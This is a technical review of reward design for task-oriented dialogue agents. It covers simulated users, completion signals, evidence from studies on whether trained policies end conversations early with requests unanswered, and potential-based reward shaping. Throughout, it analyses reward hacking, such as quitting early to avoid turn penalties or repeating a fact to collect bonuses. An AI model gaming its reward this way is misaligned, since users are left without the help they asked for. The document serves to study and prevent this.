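Even a perfect check is of little use if the user leaves before making every request. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, flags conversations spoiled by the simulated caller. In 63.9% of the 714 it flagged, the caller ended the call too soon. For example, the caller might supply the last detail the agent needed and hang up in the same turn, leaving the agent no time to act on it.

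*EVA-Bench*'s figure is a share of faulty conversations, not of all conversations. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents that search health records, also found that simulated users sometimes left before giving all the necessary information. These early exits accounted for 19.5% of the simulator errors that forced the researchers to rerun a conversation.

A stored-goal check counts such conversations as failures even if the policy did everything right. This weakens the incentive to answer earlier requests, since the conversation will probably fail anyway. If the completion signal is the user's goodbye, the policy gets the full reward for an unfinished task. Developers can avoid both problems by removing these conversations before training, as *EVA-Bench* does before scoring.

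Simulated users vary widely in how often they make errors. Barres and colleagues report a 40% error rate for τ-bench's simulated retail customers, with 12% critical errors. For their own telecom customers, whose behaviour depends on a simulated phone, the rates were 16% and 6%. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), researchers read 312 replies from a simulated user and judged only 4 to be wrong. This rate is per reply, so the share of conversations with at least one error could be higher.

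### When a customer stops replying

Companies that sell customer-service agents also need a completion signal, partly because some charge for each resolved case. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin. The company counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, or if the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help, which Intercom calls an assumed resolution.

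Intercom states that a conversation counts as an assumed resolution if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Intercom charges once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks. A conversation in which the customer asks two questions, gets one answer and gives up could therefore count as fully resolved.

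Intercom's rules exclude some unfinished conversations. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, the conversation doesn't count. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge. But this correction misses customers who phone instead, start a new conversation or give up.

In a May 2026 post on Intercom's forum, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, a customer points out that silence doesn't reliably show that a problem was solved. Even someone who confirms that an answer worked may find out later that it didn't.

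Under Zendesk's 2024 rules, a chatbot conversation could count as resolved after 72 hours without activity if an AI evaluation had found the bot's response relevant. But a relevant response can still leave out part of what the customer asked.

Since May 2026, Zendesk has separated "contained" resolutions, where nobody had to step in or follow up, from "verified" ones, where further evidence indicates that the outcome was complete and satisfactory (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). Zendesk bills only for verified resolutions, but its headline resolution rate now includes both. If 45 of 100 conversations are verified and 20 are contained, the reported rate rises from 45% to 65% even though the agent behaves the same way.

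Both companies describe these measures as ways to bill customers and report performance, not as training rewards. The measures aren't evidence that either company's agent ends conversations early. But a developer who trained an agent on them would give it little reason to answer a second question from a customer who was likely to leave quietly.

### Tests for skipped requests

The easiest test is to score an agent that does nothing. If it passes some tasks, the developer should report those separately and find out what a real agent would have to do to fail them. It also helps to score an agent that recites everything it knows and one that answers only the first request.

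A developer can estimate q directly by removing one answer from each conversation that passed and scoring the conversations again. If 60 of 200 shortened conversations still pass, the signal catches about 70% of missing answers. The removed answers should include refusals and facts given only in words, since a database comparison can miss both.

Developers should measure recall separately for each kind of request. A system that gives the phone number 98% of the time, the address 97% and the postcode 60% has an average recall of 85%, but the average doesn't show that the problem is mainly with postcodes. Developers should also record whether the user asked for the missing item and who ended the conversation. They can then tell whether the policy ended the conversation too early, the user forgot to ask, or the simulator ended it.

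Measuring success separately by number of requests can reveal a policy that stops after the first answer. If a policy answers each request 95% of the time, independently of the others, it should fully answer about 95% of users with one request, 90% with two and 86% with three. A policy that answers the first request equally often and then says *bye* would score 95% with one request and zero with two or more. If 70% of users had only one request, its overall success rate would be 66.5%, which could easily be mistaken for generally poor performance. A steep decline doesn't prove that a policy ends conversations early, because longer conversations also leave more room for misunderstanding. Sierra reports that voice agents sometimes complete one part of a request and omit the rest.

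The developer should then repeat the measurements with a different simulator. Jain and Sandhu tested one GPT-5.5 agent on 375 customer-service tasks, changing only the simulated user, and the average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators. The simulated user made a mistake in 24.4% of the successful conversations, so a developer should read those as well as the failed ones.

Tests with people can show whether the simulators are the problem. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded in 61% of τ²-bench conversations with human users, but in no more than 40% with any of the simulators built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The analysis attributed at least 93% of the failures in one simulator's conversations to the simulator, compared with 21% attributed to the users in human conversations. Developers can copy the design of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation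 for Agentic Tasks* (2026), in which people replace the simulator while the agent, the tasks and the scoring stay the same.

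## Do trained policies really leave requests unanswered?

Some trained policies do leave requests unanswered, but no study appears to have counted how often a policy ends a conversation without answering a request it could have met. Researchers usually report success rates, inform F1 and average dialogue lengths, so readers have to infer the policy's behavior from those.

The clearest case is GP-MBCM, which Takanobu and colleagues trained on the 80/−40 reward in 2019. Its three-turn conversations had an inform F1 of 19.0%, a match rate of 44.3% and a success rate of 28.9%. The recorded conversations between people that the researchers used for comparison averaged 7.37 turns.

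The low F1 doesn't by itself show that GP-MBCM skipped requests, since a score of 19% is possible with any recall from 11% to 100%. The success rate raises that minimum, because every successful conversation has full recall. Unless those conversations contained unusually few requests, overall recall was at least about 27%, and precision was therefore at most about 15%. At that precision, at least five of every six facts GP-MBCM gave were ones the user hadn't asked for.

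GP-MBCM also left requests unanswered. When Takanobu and colleagues tested another policy on 1,000 simulated users, they could compute a match rate for only 549, because the other 451 had nothing to book. A conversation with a user who has nothing to book succeeds if the user gets all the requested information. If GP-MBCM met the same mix of users and answered every request, it would have succeeded in at least 45% of conversations. Its actual rate was 28.9%, so at least 16% of its conversations ended with a request unanswered. The true share is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that GP-MBCM failed every user who had a booking to make.

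### Was the turn penalty to blame?

GP-MBCM's conversations scored badly even on the reward it was trained on, which included the turn penalty that Takanobu and colleagues blame. They scored about −8 points each, compared with about 21 for PPO's longer ones. These figures ignore discounting and assume one penalty per exchange, but neither choice affects the comparison much. With γ = 0.99, PPO's score drops to about 19, and with a penalty for every utterance by either side, the scores become −11 for GP-MBCM and 11 for PPO. GP-MBCM's conversations would score as well as PPO's only if the turn penalty were more than 5 points instead of 1.

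PPO trained on the hand-written reward fell far short of the best available behaviour. When PPO was trained instead on a reward learned from human conversations, it produced a policy that averaged 7.64 turns per conversation and would earn about 56 points under the hand-written reward. That policy succeeded much more often than either of the two trained on the hand-written reward, and would also score higher under it. This suggests that the two policies were poorly trained, rather than that quitting maximises the reward.

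The comparison between GP-MBCM and PPO depends on using the paper's reward. Under the PyDial reward (20 for success, −1 per turn), GP-MBCM would earn 2.8 and PPO 2.0. GP-MBCM's inventors used the PyDial reward, so keeping their settings would have slightly favored the short conversations. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, and the policy with the learned reward would still be far ahead, at 9.7.

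The results from the method's inventors are also hard to reconcile with the turn-penalty explanation. In *Policy Committee for Adaptation in Multi-Domain Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Gašić, Mrkšić and colleagues (2015) trained one policy per domain and combined all of them in each decision, giving more weight to those with more certain estimates. After 2,500 training conversations in each of three domains, the system succeeded in 87–90% of simulated conversations and averaged 6.4 to 8.0 turns. Relative to the reward for success, their turn penalty was four times as large as the one in the 2019 experiment, yet the method didn't produce three-turn conversations.

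Their tasks were easier, because each test conversation stayed within one domain. Their system also chose one action per turn, while the policies in the 2019 experiment could output any combination of dialogue acts. That difference may account for the short conversations. In the 2019 set-up, only the simulated user could end a conversation, so something in GP-MBCM's output must have made the users leave.

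*agenda.py*, a public copy of a later version of the group's simulator, contains a plausible trigger. The simulated user normally leaves once every request has an answer and every booking is made. It also leaves if the system reports that nothing matches or that it can't make the booking, provided the user has no alternative in either case. The program checks for these reports before it processes anything else in the system's turn, so the simulated user never registers any answers given in the same turn. A report that no restaurant matches can end the conversation even if the user still needs a train.

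A badly trained policy that outputs many acts at once could easily include one of these reports by accident. Its conversations would then be short, with unanswered requests and many unwanted facts, even without any incentive from the turn penalty. This is an inference, since the 2019 version of the program may have been different and the published results don't include GP-MBCM's conversations. Anyone with the logs could check it by counting how many conversations ended just after such a report.

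### A film recommender that stopped after three utterances

In the more recent *IAI MovieBot 2.0*, Bernard, Kostric and Balog (2024) trained policies for a system that recommends films to simulated users. One policy, trained with the A2C algorithm, averaged 3.2 utterances per conversation and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The researchers themselves thought it might be ending conversations before it could recommend anything.

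| Policy | Success rate | Utterances | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 1.9% | 3.2 | −181 |
| DQN | 14.4% | 33.3 | −286 |
| DQN, with each side's last act added to the state | 50.4% | 17.1 | −88 |

DQN, which learns to estimate the return from each action, had longer conversations than A2C and succeeded more often, but earned less training reward. The likely reason is an unusual penalty of 1,000 points if the program hit an error while updating its record of the conversation. By comparison, the system earned 100 if the user accepted a recommendation, −50 if the user rejected them all and −100 if it made none. Every extra utterance is another chance to hit that error. A policy that always ended the conversation immediately, before an error could occur, would earn −100, which is better than A2C or DQN and only 12 points worse than the best policy in the table.

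The reported figures aren't fully consistent. Bernard and colleagues report faulty updates in 62.8% of DQN's conversations, which at 1,000 points each would put its average below −600, so some of those faults must not have been penalized. They also allow for a reward at each turn without giving its size. Still, the case shows that any large penalty that becomes more likely as a conversation goes on can discourage long conversations, just as a turn penalty can.

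### Changing the balance between success and length

Another way to find out whether the reward causes short, unsuccessful conversations is to change the reward and retrain. Ultes and colleagues did this in six domains. Their reward was

40·w·s − 2·(1 − w)·T

where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, T is the number of turns, and w is the weight on success. At w = 0.5, this is the usual PyDial reward. At w = 0.7, it is 28 for success and −0.6 per turn, which favours the same behaviour as 47 for success and −1 per turn.

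A single policy could handle different values of w because it received w as an input. The learning algorithm estimated the return from the state, the action and w, so it could apply what it learned at one balance to similar ones. Training this policy took 3,000 conversations per domain, compared with 9,000 for nine separate policies.

Success typically rose with w and then levelled off, and they picked a value of w near that point. They trained an ordinary policy with this value for 4,000 conversations and compared it with one trained on the usual reward. The last column below gives both policies' scores under the usual reward, which is 20 for success and −1 per turn.

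| Domain | Chosen success reward | Success rate | Turns | Score by the usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8% → 86.2% | 6.4 → 6.3 | 11.4 → 10.9 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1% → 79.8% | 8.1 → 8.2 | 6.9 → 7.8 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4% → 65.7% | 8.5 → 9.1 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7% → 69.4% | 8.0 → 8.0 | 5.3 → 5.9 |
| TVs | 30 | 75.7% → 80.5% | 7.4 → 7.4 | 7.7 → 8.7 |
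| Laptops | 47 | 44.6% → 54.6% | 7.5 → 8.7 | 1.4 → 2.2 |

In the laptop result, the usual reward already favoured the longer conversations. The extra 10 percentage points of success added 2 points under that reward, while the extra 1.2 turns subtracted only 1.2. The last column therefore suggests that the policy trained on the usual reward had failed to learn the longer conversations, rather than given up because extra turns weren't worth the penalty.

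The other domains show similar results. Wherever the success reward went up, the new policy scored at least as well by the old reward, although for San Francisco restaurants the difference disappears with rounding. For TVs and both kinds of hotel, success rose by 3 to 5 percentage points with almost no change in conversation length, so the original policies can't have been failing mainly because their conversations were too short.

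The way the algorithm explores may explain why a larger success reward would help a policy learn what the smaller one already favoured. The algorithm adds random variation to its estimates before it picks an action, and the amount of variation doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. A larger success reward widens the gaps between the estimates for good and bad actions, so the variation causes fewer bad choices. Ultes and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

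Reward balancing has some practical limits as a remedy. It picked a poor balance for Cambridge restaurants, where the curves from separately trained policies had a different shape. Ultes and colleagues suspect that the cause is the part of the algorithm that generalises from one balance to another, and they suggest setting a minimum weight on success. Designers also choose the balance from overall success and average dialogue length, so they could pick one that looks good without finding out which part of the user's goal the policy fails to meet. Changing the balance also doesn't help if the completion signal doesn't depend on whether the system answered the request.

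That last problem shouldn't arise in these experiments. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018), which describes the Cambridge group's simulated user, counts a conversation as successful only if the system offers the right item and provides all the further information the user asked for, with no reward for a partly completed task.

### When fewer successes earned more

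In some cases in the PyDial benchmark, a trained policy succeeded less often than hand-written rules but received a higher average reward. Casanueva and colleagues didn't publish average dialogue lengths, but the reward formula lets us calculate them by multiplying the success rate by 20 and subtracting the average reward.

On Cambridge restaurants with 15% of the input corrupted, the rule-based policy succeeded 96.7% of the time in 8.3 turns, for a reward of 11.0. DQN succeeded 93.4% of the time in 6.8 turns, for a reward of 11.9. Its extra failures lowered its reward by about 0.7 points, but its shorter dialogues raised it by about 1.6. With "unfriendly" users, another algorithm, eNAC, succeeded 91.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the rule-based policy, but it finished 1.7 turns sooner and its reward was 0.8 points higher. In both cases, the policy that failed more users received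 the higher reward. Under the 80/−40 reward, the rule-based policy would have scored higher.

These are the best examples of a standard reward giving higher scores to shorter and less successful conversations. They don't show that the policies skipped requests, though, because a system with corrupted input can also save turns by not checking what it heard, and it will then sometimes offer the wrong restaurant.

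The pattern disappears in the larger domains. DQN had shorter conversations than the rule-based policy on 10 of the 12 tasks involving laptops or San Francisco restaurants, but it succeeded less often and earned less reward on all 12. For laptops with unfriendly users, DQN took 9.1 turns, succeeded 45.5% of the time and earned an average reward of zero. The rule-based policy took 11.5 turns, succeeded 85.1% of the time and earned an average reward of 5.5. A2C often had longer conversations and still failed. On one laptop task, it took two more turns than the rule-based policy and succeeded less than a third as often.

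Training can also shorten conversations without any loss to the user. In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (2017), a conversation counted as successful only if the system had filled every request. Successful conversations still tended to get shorter as training went on, which skipped requests can't explain. *User Modeling for Task Oriented Dialogues* (2018) compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with one trained by supervised learning. The reinforcement-learning policy completed more tasks and took considerably fewer turns with every simulated user.

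### Counting the missing answers

A few studies come closer to counting unanswered requests directly. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, tested 16 complete systems on the same 1,000 user goals and reported recall separately from precision. Two of the systems differed only in their policy. One used hand-written rules, and the other used GDPL, the 2019 policy with the learned reward.

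| Policy | Recall | Precision | Match rate | Success rate | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 91% | 79% | 90.5% | 80.9% | 6.8 |
| GDPL | 69% | 72% | 68.3% | 54.1% | 10.9 |

The trained policy left out 31% of the requested information, compared with 9% for the rule-based policy. It also took four more turns per conversation than the rule-based policy, so it seems to have got stuck and probably wasn't ending conversations early. The same policy had succeeded 86.5% of the time in 2019, when it exchanged dialogue acts directly with the simulated user and there were no errors from interpreting sentences.

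Another system, LaRL, writes its replies directly instead of choosing dialogue acts first, and was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Its recall was 68% and its precision 40%, so it left out about a third of what users asked for, and most of the information it gave was unrequested. Its conversations lasted 13 turns. HDSA, a comparable system that learned from labelled conversations without that fine-tuning, had an even lower recall of 62%. Missing answers are evidently common even in systems trained without a turn penalty.

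*ConvLab-2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides a tool that lists missing answers by type. In a demonstration with a hand-written policy, the most frequently missing answer in the hotel domain was the hotel's phone number, at 25%. The main problem seemed to arise before the policy made any decision, in the component that interprets the user's sentences. This component often confused hotels with other places, and took 34% of requests for a hotel's postcode to be about a hospital.

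Those unanswered requests led to long conversations. The simulated user kept repeating the question until the conversation reached its maximum length, and requests for the phone number caused 53% of such loops in the hotel domain. This makes the simulator poorly suited to studying whether policies end conversations early. Ignoring a question doesn't save a turn if the user asks again, and a policy can't end the conversation early if only the user can end it. PyDial's policies can choose *bye*, but the published results don't include how often they did or what was still unanswered when they did.

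Failed conversations can run on for other reasons too. *Rescue Conversations from Dead-ends* (Zhao, Dastani and colleagues, 2024) studies conversations that have become impossible to complete, for example because the system has misheard the user's city and no cinema in its database fits. In one example, the system asks about price and offers to buy the tickets before saying again that there are none. Repetition played a part in only about 17.6% of the 10,000 dead-end conversations sampled. Once a conversation reaches a dead end it can't succeed, so with a turn penalty and little discounting the best action is to stop, but the policies did the opposite of ending early and carried on.

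Even a direct measurement of recall needs a baseline. In the human conversations from the 2019 comparison, recall was 86.75%. Takanobu and colleagues think the people playing the users sometimes forgot to ask for everything on their list. A policy with the same recall might therefore have answered every question it received.

Tests with people have not settled this. For the 2020 comparison, the researchers hired 100 people to talk to each of five systems and judge whether the task had succeeded. The success rate of the system with hand-written rules fell from 80.9% in simulation to 62%, and that of one version of LaRL fell from 40.4% to 14%. The researchers didn't report recall for these conversations. In one that they printed, a person never got the phone number they had asked for, but that system's policy was a set of hand-written rules.

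## Can reward shaping prevent early ending?

Reward shaping adds rewards during a conversation, so that the policy gets feedback before the end. This can help a policy that ends conversations early because it has never learned to complete the user's request. If ending early gives the highest total reward, the standard form of shaping can't help, because it doesn't change which policy is best.

Other kinds of bonus can change the best policy in ways the designer didn't intend. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Similarly, a dialogue system that earned a bonus every time it gave a requested fact could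 keep repeating the phone number as long as the bonus was larger than the turn penalty.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a score, called its potential and written Φ. Moving from one state to the next then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Without discounting, the shaping reward for riding towards the goal equals the penalty for riding back, so a full circle earns no shaping reward overall. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also showed that other kinds of bonus come with no such guarantee unless the designer knows how the environment responds to each action.

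### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose a conversation lasts three turns and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. For a conversation of T turns with an original return of R, this gives

shaped return = R + γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

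The policy can't influence Φ(start), because the conversation starts before it acts. If Φ(end) is always zero, shaping adds the same amount to every conversation that starts from the same state, so it doesn't change how their returns rank.

Suppose a system has just booked a restaurant, and the user still wants the phone number, address and postcode. Assume no discounting, and let the potential Φ be the negative of the number of unanswered requests. Φ starts at −3, and each answer raises it by 1.

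If Φ is zero at the end, a system that answers all three requests collects 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points from shaping. A system that answers one request and then says *bye* also collects 3 points, 1 for the answer and 2 for *bye*, which moves Φ from −2 to 0. A system that says *bye* immediately collects 3 points for that move.

If Φ instead keeps its last value, a system that quits with two requests unanswered collects only 1 point, and one that quits immediately collects nothing. The table shows the total reward from this point on under the PyDial reward, with a completion signal that checks only the booking. Each answer takes one turn, and so does *bye*.

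| What the system does after booking | No shaping | Shaping, Φ = 0 at the end | Shaping, last Φ kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says *bye* at once | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| Answers one request, then *bye* | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| Answers two requests, then *bye* | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Answers all three, then *bye* | 16 | 19 | 19 |

With Φ = 0 at the end, shaping adds 3 points to every row, so quitting at once is still best. If Φ instead keeps its last value, all four choices score the same, because the shaping reward for each answer exactly offsets its turn penalty. If each unanswered request also lowered Φ by 2 instead of 1, answering everything would score 3 points more than quitting at once. But this would amount to adding a penalty for unanswered requests, and that penalty discourages early ending only because it breaks the theorem's condition on final states.

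### The condition on final states

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of how easily this condition can fail. An agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the agent scores higher by choosing the zero-reward state.

Setting the potential to zero wherever a conversation stops solves the problem. Without discounting, any value works if every ending shares it. With discounting, a shared nonzero value can still affect when it is best to stop, because the formula multiplies it by γᵀ, which depends on the length of the conversation. If every ending has a potential of 10 and γ = 0.95, stopping at the fourth turn earns about 0.8 points more from shaping than stopping at the sixth.

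Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the final turn, but found that this doesn't solve the problem. In the restaurant example, *bye* doesn't change the number of unanswered requests, so leaving out that reward has the same effect as keeping the last value of Φ.

Conversations that reach the turn limit also need a final potential of zero. Otherwise, the policy can gain or lose points by choosing between *bye* and running out of turns.

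Zhou, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2017) seem to have made a mistake of this kind in *End-to-End Offline Goal-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning via Policy Gradient*. They trained a system to write replies word by word, using the similarity between its unfinished reply and a human agent's reply as the potential. They set the potential of a finished reply to zero, but their printed formula for the last word's reward doesn't subtract the potential of the reply so far. The system would therefore keep the bonus, although they state that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The effect is probably small, because the main reward already includes similarity to the human reply.

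In *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013) trained a restaurant system using a return made up entirely of the final potential. The system had to find out the user's preferred location, price range and type of food. The researchers scored 600 simulated conversations, estimated the value of each state from those scores, and used these values as potentials. The resulting policy averaged 11.6 turns and confirmed all three preferences with the user. A policy that received the exact score at the end of each conversation averaged 8.55 turns and only 0.8 confirmed preferences.

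The states recorded how many preferences the system had filled in and confirmed, but not how many turns had passed. The reward therefore couldn't fully reflect the length of each conversation, which may be why the first policy took three more turns. Its average score was higher (0.13 compared with 0.007), but the margins of error were about ±0.1. Neither policy left any preference blank, so the first policy used its extra turns to check answers.

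### Why the choice of potential still matters

If the reward already favours finishing, a good potential Φ can help the policy learn this sooner. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for some learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of the return. An algorithm that receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero learns exactly as it would without shaping if its initial estimate for every action in a state were the value of Φ in that state.

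A bad set of initial estimates can encourage early ending. The table uses the three requests again, but with a completion signal that checks every answer. It shows the reward for a single turn under two potentials, both set to zero at the end.

| Action | No shaping | Φ = −(unanswered requests) | Φ = 19 − (unanswered requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says *bye* with three requests unanswered | −1 | 2 | −17 |
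| Answers a request | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Says *bye* with everything answered | 19 | 19 | 0 |

In all three columns, finishing earns 17 points more in total than quitting immediately. But a learner that has never completed a conversation has never received the success reward. With the first potential, its best result so far is the 2 points for quitting immediately. With the second, quitting immediately loses 17 points, so it quickly learns that this is a mistake.

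The second potential works well because it equals the best return available from each state. Ng and colleagues' results suggest approximating this return when choosing a potential. In one of their test tasks, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they estimated the remaining penalty from the number already collected. In a conversation, the number of requests answered could be used in the same way.

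Even this potential doesn't help if the completion signal checks only the booking. Saying *bye* with three requests unanswered would then earn 3 points, while answering them all and then saying *bye* would earn zero.

### Potentials from users' reactions

Designers rarely know the best return from each state, so researchers have tried to estimate a conversation's progress in other ways. In *On the use of social signal for reward shaping in reinforcement learning* (2013), Ferreira and Lefèvre proposed using signs of approval or annoyance from the user, such as smiles and gestures.

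They tested the idea with simulated users and derived the signs from each user's agenda. The potential rose when the system filled in more of the user's goal, and fell when the conversation dragged on or the user had to correct a mistake. It was also lower when more items, including unanswered requests, were left on the agenda. They combined these signs into a potential with five levels, from −1 to 1.

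Averaged over 50 training runs, the policy with shaping needed about 100 conversations to reach the level that the ordinary policy reached after 200. Random cues made learning slower than no shaping. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but not that a learner will find that policy quickly.

Shaping also helped when some of the information was wrong. In one test, the system misunderstood 20% of what users said and the final success rating was wrong 10% of the time. After 400 training conversations, policies succeeded 91.1% of the time without shaping, 93.4% with shaping from accurate cues, and 92.5% when 20% of the cues were reversed. With half the cues reversed, the rate fell to 89.3%. Detecting such cues from real faces and voices would be a harder test.

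### Potentials learned from whole conversations

Ferreira and Lefèvre's simulated cues depended on knowing the user's goal. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, trained a neural network to provide a potential without this information. They used the Cambridge restaurant task and the PyDial reward. Their method had three steps:

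1. A simulated user talked to the system, and a check of the user's goal determined the return of each conversation.
2. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier turns, read each conversation and output one number per turn. Training adjusted the network so that these numbers added up to the return of the whole conversation.
3. When the researchers trained a new policy, they used the network's output at each turn as Φ and added the shaping reward to the usual one.

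At each turn, the network received 147 numbers describing what the user probably wanted, the latest act on each side and how much of the 30-turn limit the conversation had used. The researchers tried three types of network and chose a GRU. It predicted returns about as well after training on 1,000 conversations as on 18,000, so a developer could perhaps train it without a simulator, using conversations that people had scored.

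The researchers used simulated users to train ten policies per method and test them after every 50 conversations. Over the first 1,000 conversations, policies with the learned potential improved faster than those without shaping. They also improved faster than policies with a hand-written potential based on Ferreira and Lefèvre's work, even though that potential used the user's goal.

The researchers then trained policies from scratch, each on 400 conversations with paid users. The policies with shaping again learned faster early on, though there were only three with shaping and three without. The researchers reported both results as learning curves of average reward, which don't show whether the policies answered more of the users' requests.

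In this method, the network learned to divide the return among the turns, which is odd because a potential should estimate the return still to come. If a six-turn conversation earned 14 points and the network divided them equally, it would output about 2.3 at every turn. The differences between turns would be almost zero, so shaping would provide hardly any guidance. The learned potential evidently helped anyway, presumably because the network gave some turns higher numbers than others.

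Su and colleagues also don't mention setting the potential to zero at the end of the dialogue. If they kept the last value, the policy would have had an extra incentive to end dialogues in states that the network scored highly.

### Potentials from human demonstrations

Wang, Peng and Wong (2020), in *Learning Efficient Dialogue Policy from Demonstrations through Shaping*, based the potential on conversations between people. The potential was close to 1 if a person had taken the same action in a similar state, and 0 if nobody had taken that action in the examples. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, they used an extension of the original theorem.

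They compared a DQN policy with and without this shaping on four tasks, and gave both versions the human examples as initial training data. With shaping, the success rate rose from 51% to 57% for restaurant bookings, but changed by no more than 2 percentage points for taxis and two versions of movie booking. Conversations became 3 to 10 turns shorter in all four tasks. Since success hardly fell in any task, skipped requests are unlikely to explain the shorter conversations.

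Their full system also used the human examples to choose actions directly, which seems to have mattered more than reward shaping. Removing the shaping changed the full system's success rate by at most 3 percentage points.

The experiment didn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the discount factor was 1 in the shaping formula and 0.9 in the learning algorithm. The potentials in the middle of the conversation therefore no longer cancel, so a policy can gain up to 0.1 points per turn by staying in states that resemble the examples. This is only a tenth of the usual turn penalty.

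### Bonuses that change the best policy

Researchers also use the term "reward shaping" for bonuses that don't follow Ng and colleagues' formula. In *JoTR*, Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2024) added 3 points whenever their system gave a fact the user wanted or asked a relevant question, and subtracted 1 point whenever it gave any other fact or asked an irrelevant question.

Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus could make answering worthwhile even if the completion signal ignored the request, because it is larger than the turn penalty of 1. But the bonus for one requested fact also offsets the penalties for three unwanted ones, so the policy can guess without necessarily losing reward. Kwan and colleagues tried bonuses from 3 to 7 and found that larger ones encouraged the system to attempt many actions in one turn. Their rule also doesn't exclude repeated answers, so a system could in principle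 gain 2 points per turn by repeating the same phone number. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can encourage an agent to delay ending a task.

Recent work on agents built with language models uses both kinds of shaping. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model sets intermediate goals and scores the agent's progress towards them. A separate reinforcement-learning policy receives the change in this score as a potential-based reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) repeats Grześ's condition that the potential must be zero when the episode ends.

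*PGPO* (2026) uses potentials to work out which steps of a task deserve credit. It estimates these potentials by comparing runs that pass through the same state.

Other methods give up the guarantee to make learning easier. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rewards web-browsing agents for progress without meeting the theorem's strict conditions. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a failed attempt partial credit if its code resembles code from successful attempts.

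*Tev* (2026) lets agents keep credit for partial progress while ensuring that every successful attempt scores higher than every failed one. If the progress score counted requests, an agent that answered two of three could score higher than one that answered none. But the score reaches its maximum whenever the automatic check passes, so if the check doesn't cover the third request, the agent still gains nothing by answering it.

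## Which rewards charge the agent for unanswered requests?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't repair a reward that ignores some of the user's requests. Designers can instead lower the reward whenever a request goes unanswered. They can apply this penalty while the user is waiting, when the conversation ends, or to each reply separately. Which option they choose affects whether the agent can still gain by ending the conversation early.

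### A penalty for late answers

In *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020) trained a system policy and a user policy together. Only the user policy was given the goal, and only the system policy could search the database. The goals came from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 human conversations covering seven domains, including restaurants, hotels and trains.

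They split the reward into three parts:

| | System's own reward | User's own reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each turn | −5 for an empty action; −1 for not answering a request at once | −5 for an empty action; −1 for requesting information before stating every constraint | −1 |
| Each completed domain | none | none | +5 |
| End of conversation | +20 if the system did what the user actually asked, otherwise −5 | +20 if the user expressed the whole goal, otherwise −5 | +20 if the conversation met the stored goal, otherwise −5 |

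Each policy learns from its own reward plus the shared one, so for a complete success the system earns 20 points from each of the two final checks. If the user forgets to ask for the address, the stored goal is unmet, but the system can still earn its own 20 points for answering everything the user did ask. This makes the stored-goal check less unfair.

During training, Takanobu and colleagues used a neural network with three branches to estimate future reward. One branch estimates the system's own reward from the system's state, another the user's own reward from the user's state, and the third their shared reward from both states. Each branch learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate V(s) and r + γV(s′), where r is its part of the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is 0.99.

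After each turn, every branch also produces an advantage, which measures how much better the turn went than expected:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Training adjusts the system's and the user's policies, each using the sum of its own advantage and the shared advantage. A late answer therefore counts directly against the system's policy, but not the user's.

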